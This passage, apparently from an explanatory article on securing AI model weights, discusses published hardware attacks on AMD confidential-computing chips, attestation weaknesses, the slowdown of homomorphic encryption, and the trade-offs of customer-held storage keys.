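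Attacks that don't require physical access to the machine are a more direct danger when a thief has a provider's credential. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports a flaw that let anyone with administrator control of a host run code inside AMD's confidential machines. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes another attack, which let anyone who controlled a server's startup firmware read protected memory and forge attestations. AMD has released fixes for both, and the model's owner can set the key service to refuse machines that report older firmware.

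That check works only if the chip's report is genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's older Milan processors that extracted the root secret behind their attestation keys. A thief with that secret could presumably claim to have installed every update. An owner who can choose should therefore exclude Milan chips from its policy. Even with these flaws, stealing a model from a TEE is considerably harder than stealing it from an ordinary host.

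### Two alternatives

Homomorphic encryption, the technique behind CryptoNets, lets a machine calculate on encrypted data, so the owner doesn't have to trust the chip. In 2024, Chrapek and colleagues estimated that it could be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation. At that rate, an answer that normally takes two seconds would take more than five and a half hours. Newer schemes may be faster, but they would have to be far faster to serve a language model. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't prove that the provider ran the right model.

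Customer-held storage keys are comparatively cheap and barely affect speed once the model has loaded. The owner keeps the key to its stored files, and the provider has to request that key each time it loads the model. This protects old checkpoints and backups. The main drawback is reduced reliability, because the model can't start if the key service is down, and losing the key means losing the files.

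Encrypting a model's stored files does not protect the model while it runs, because the provider decrypts the weights into ordinary memory, where a thief with an administrator's credential can copy them. A thief with the credential the provider uses to request the decryption key can also decrypt the stored files, because without attestation the key service cannot check which program is requesting the key.
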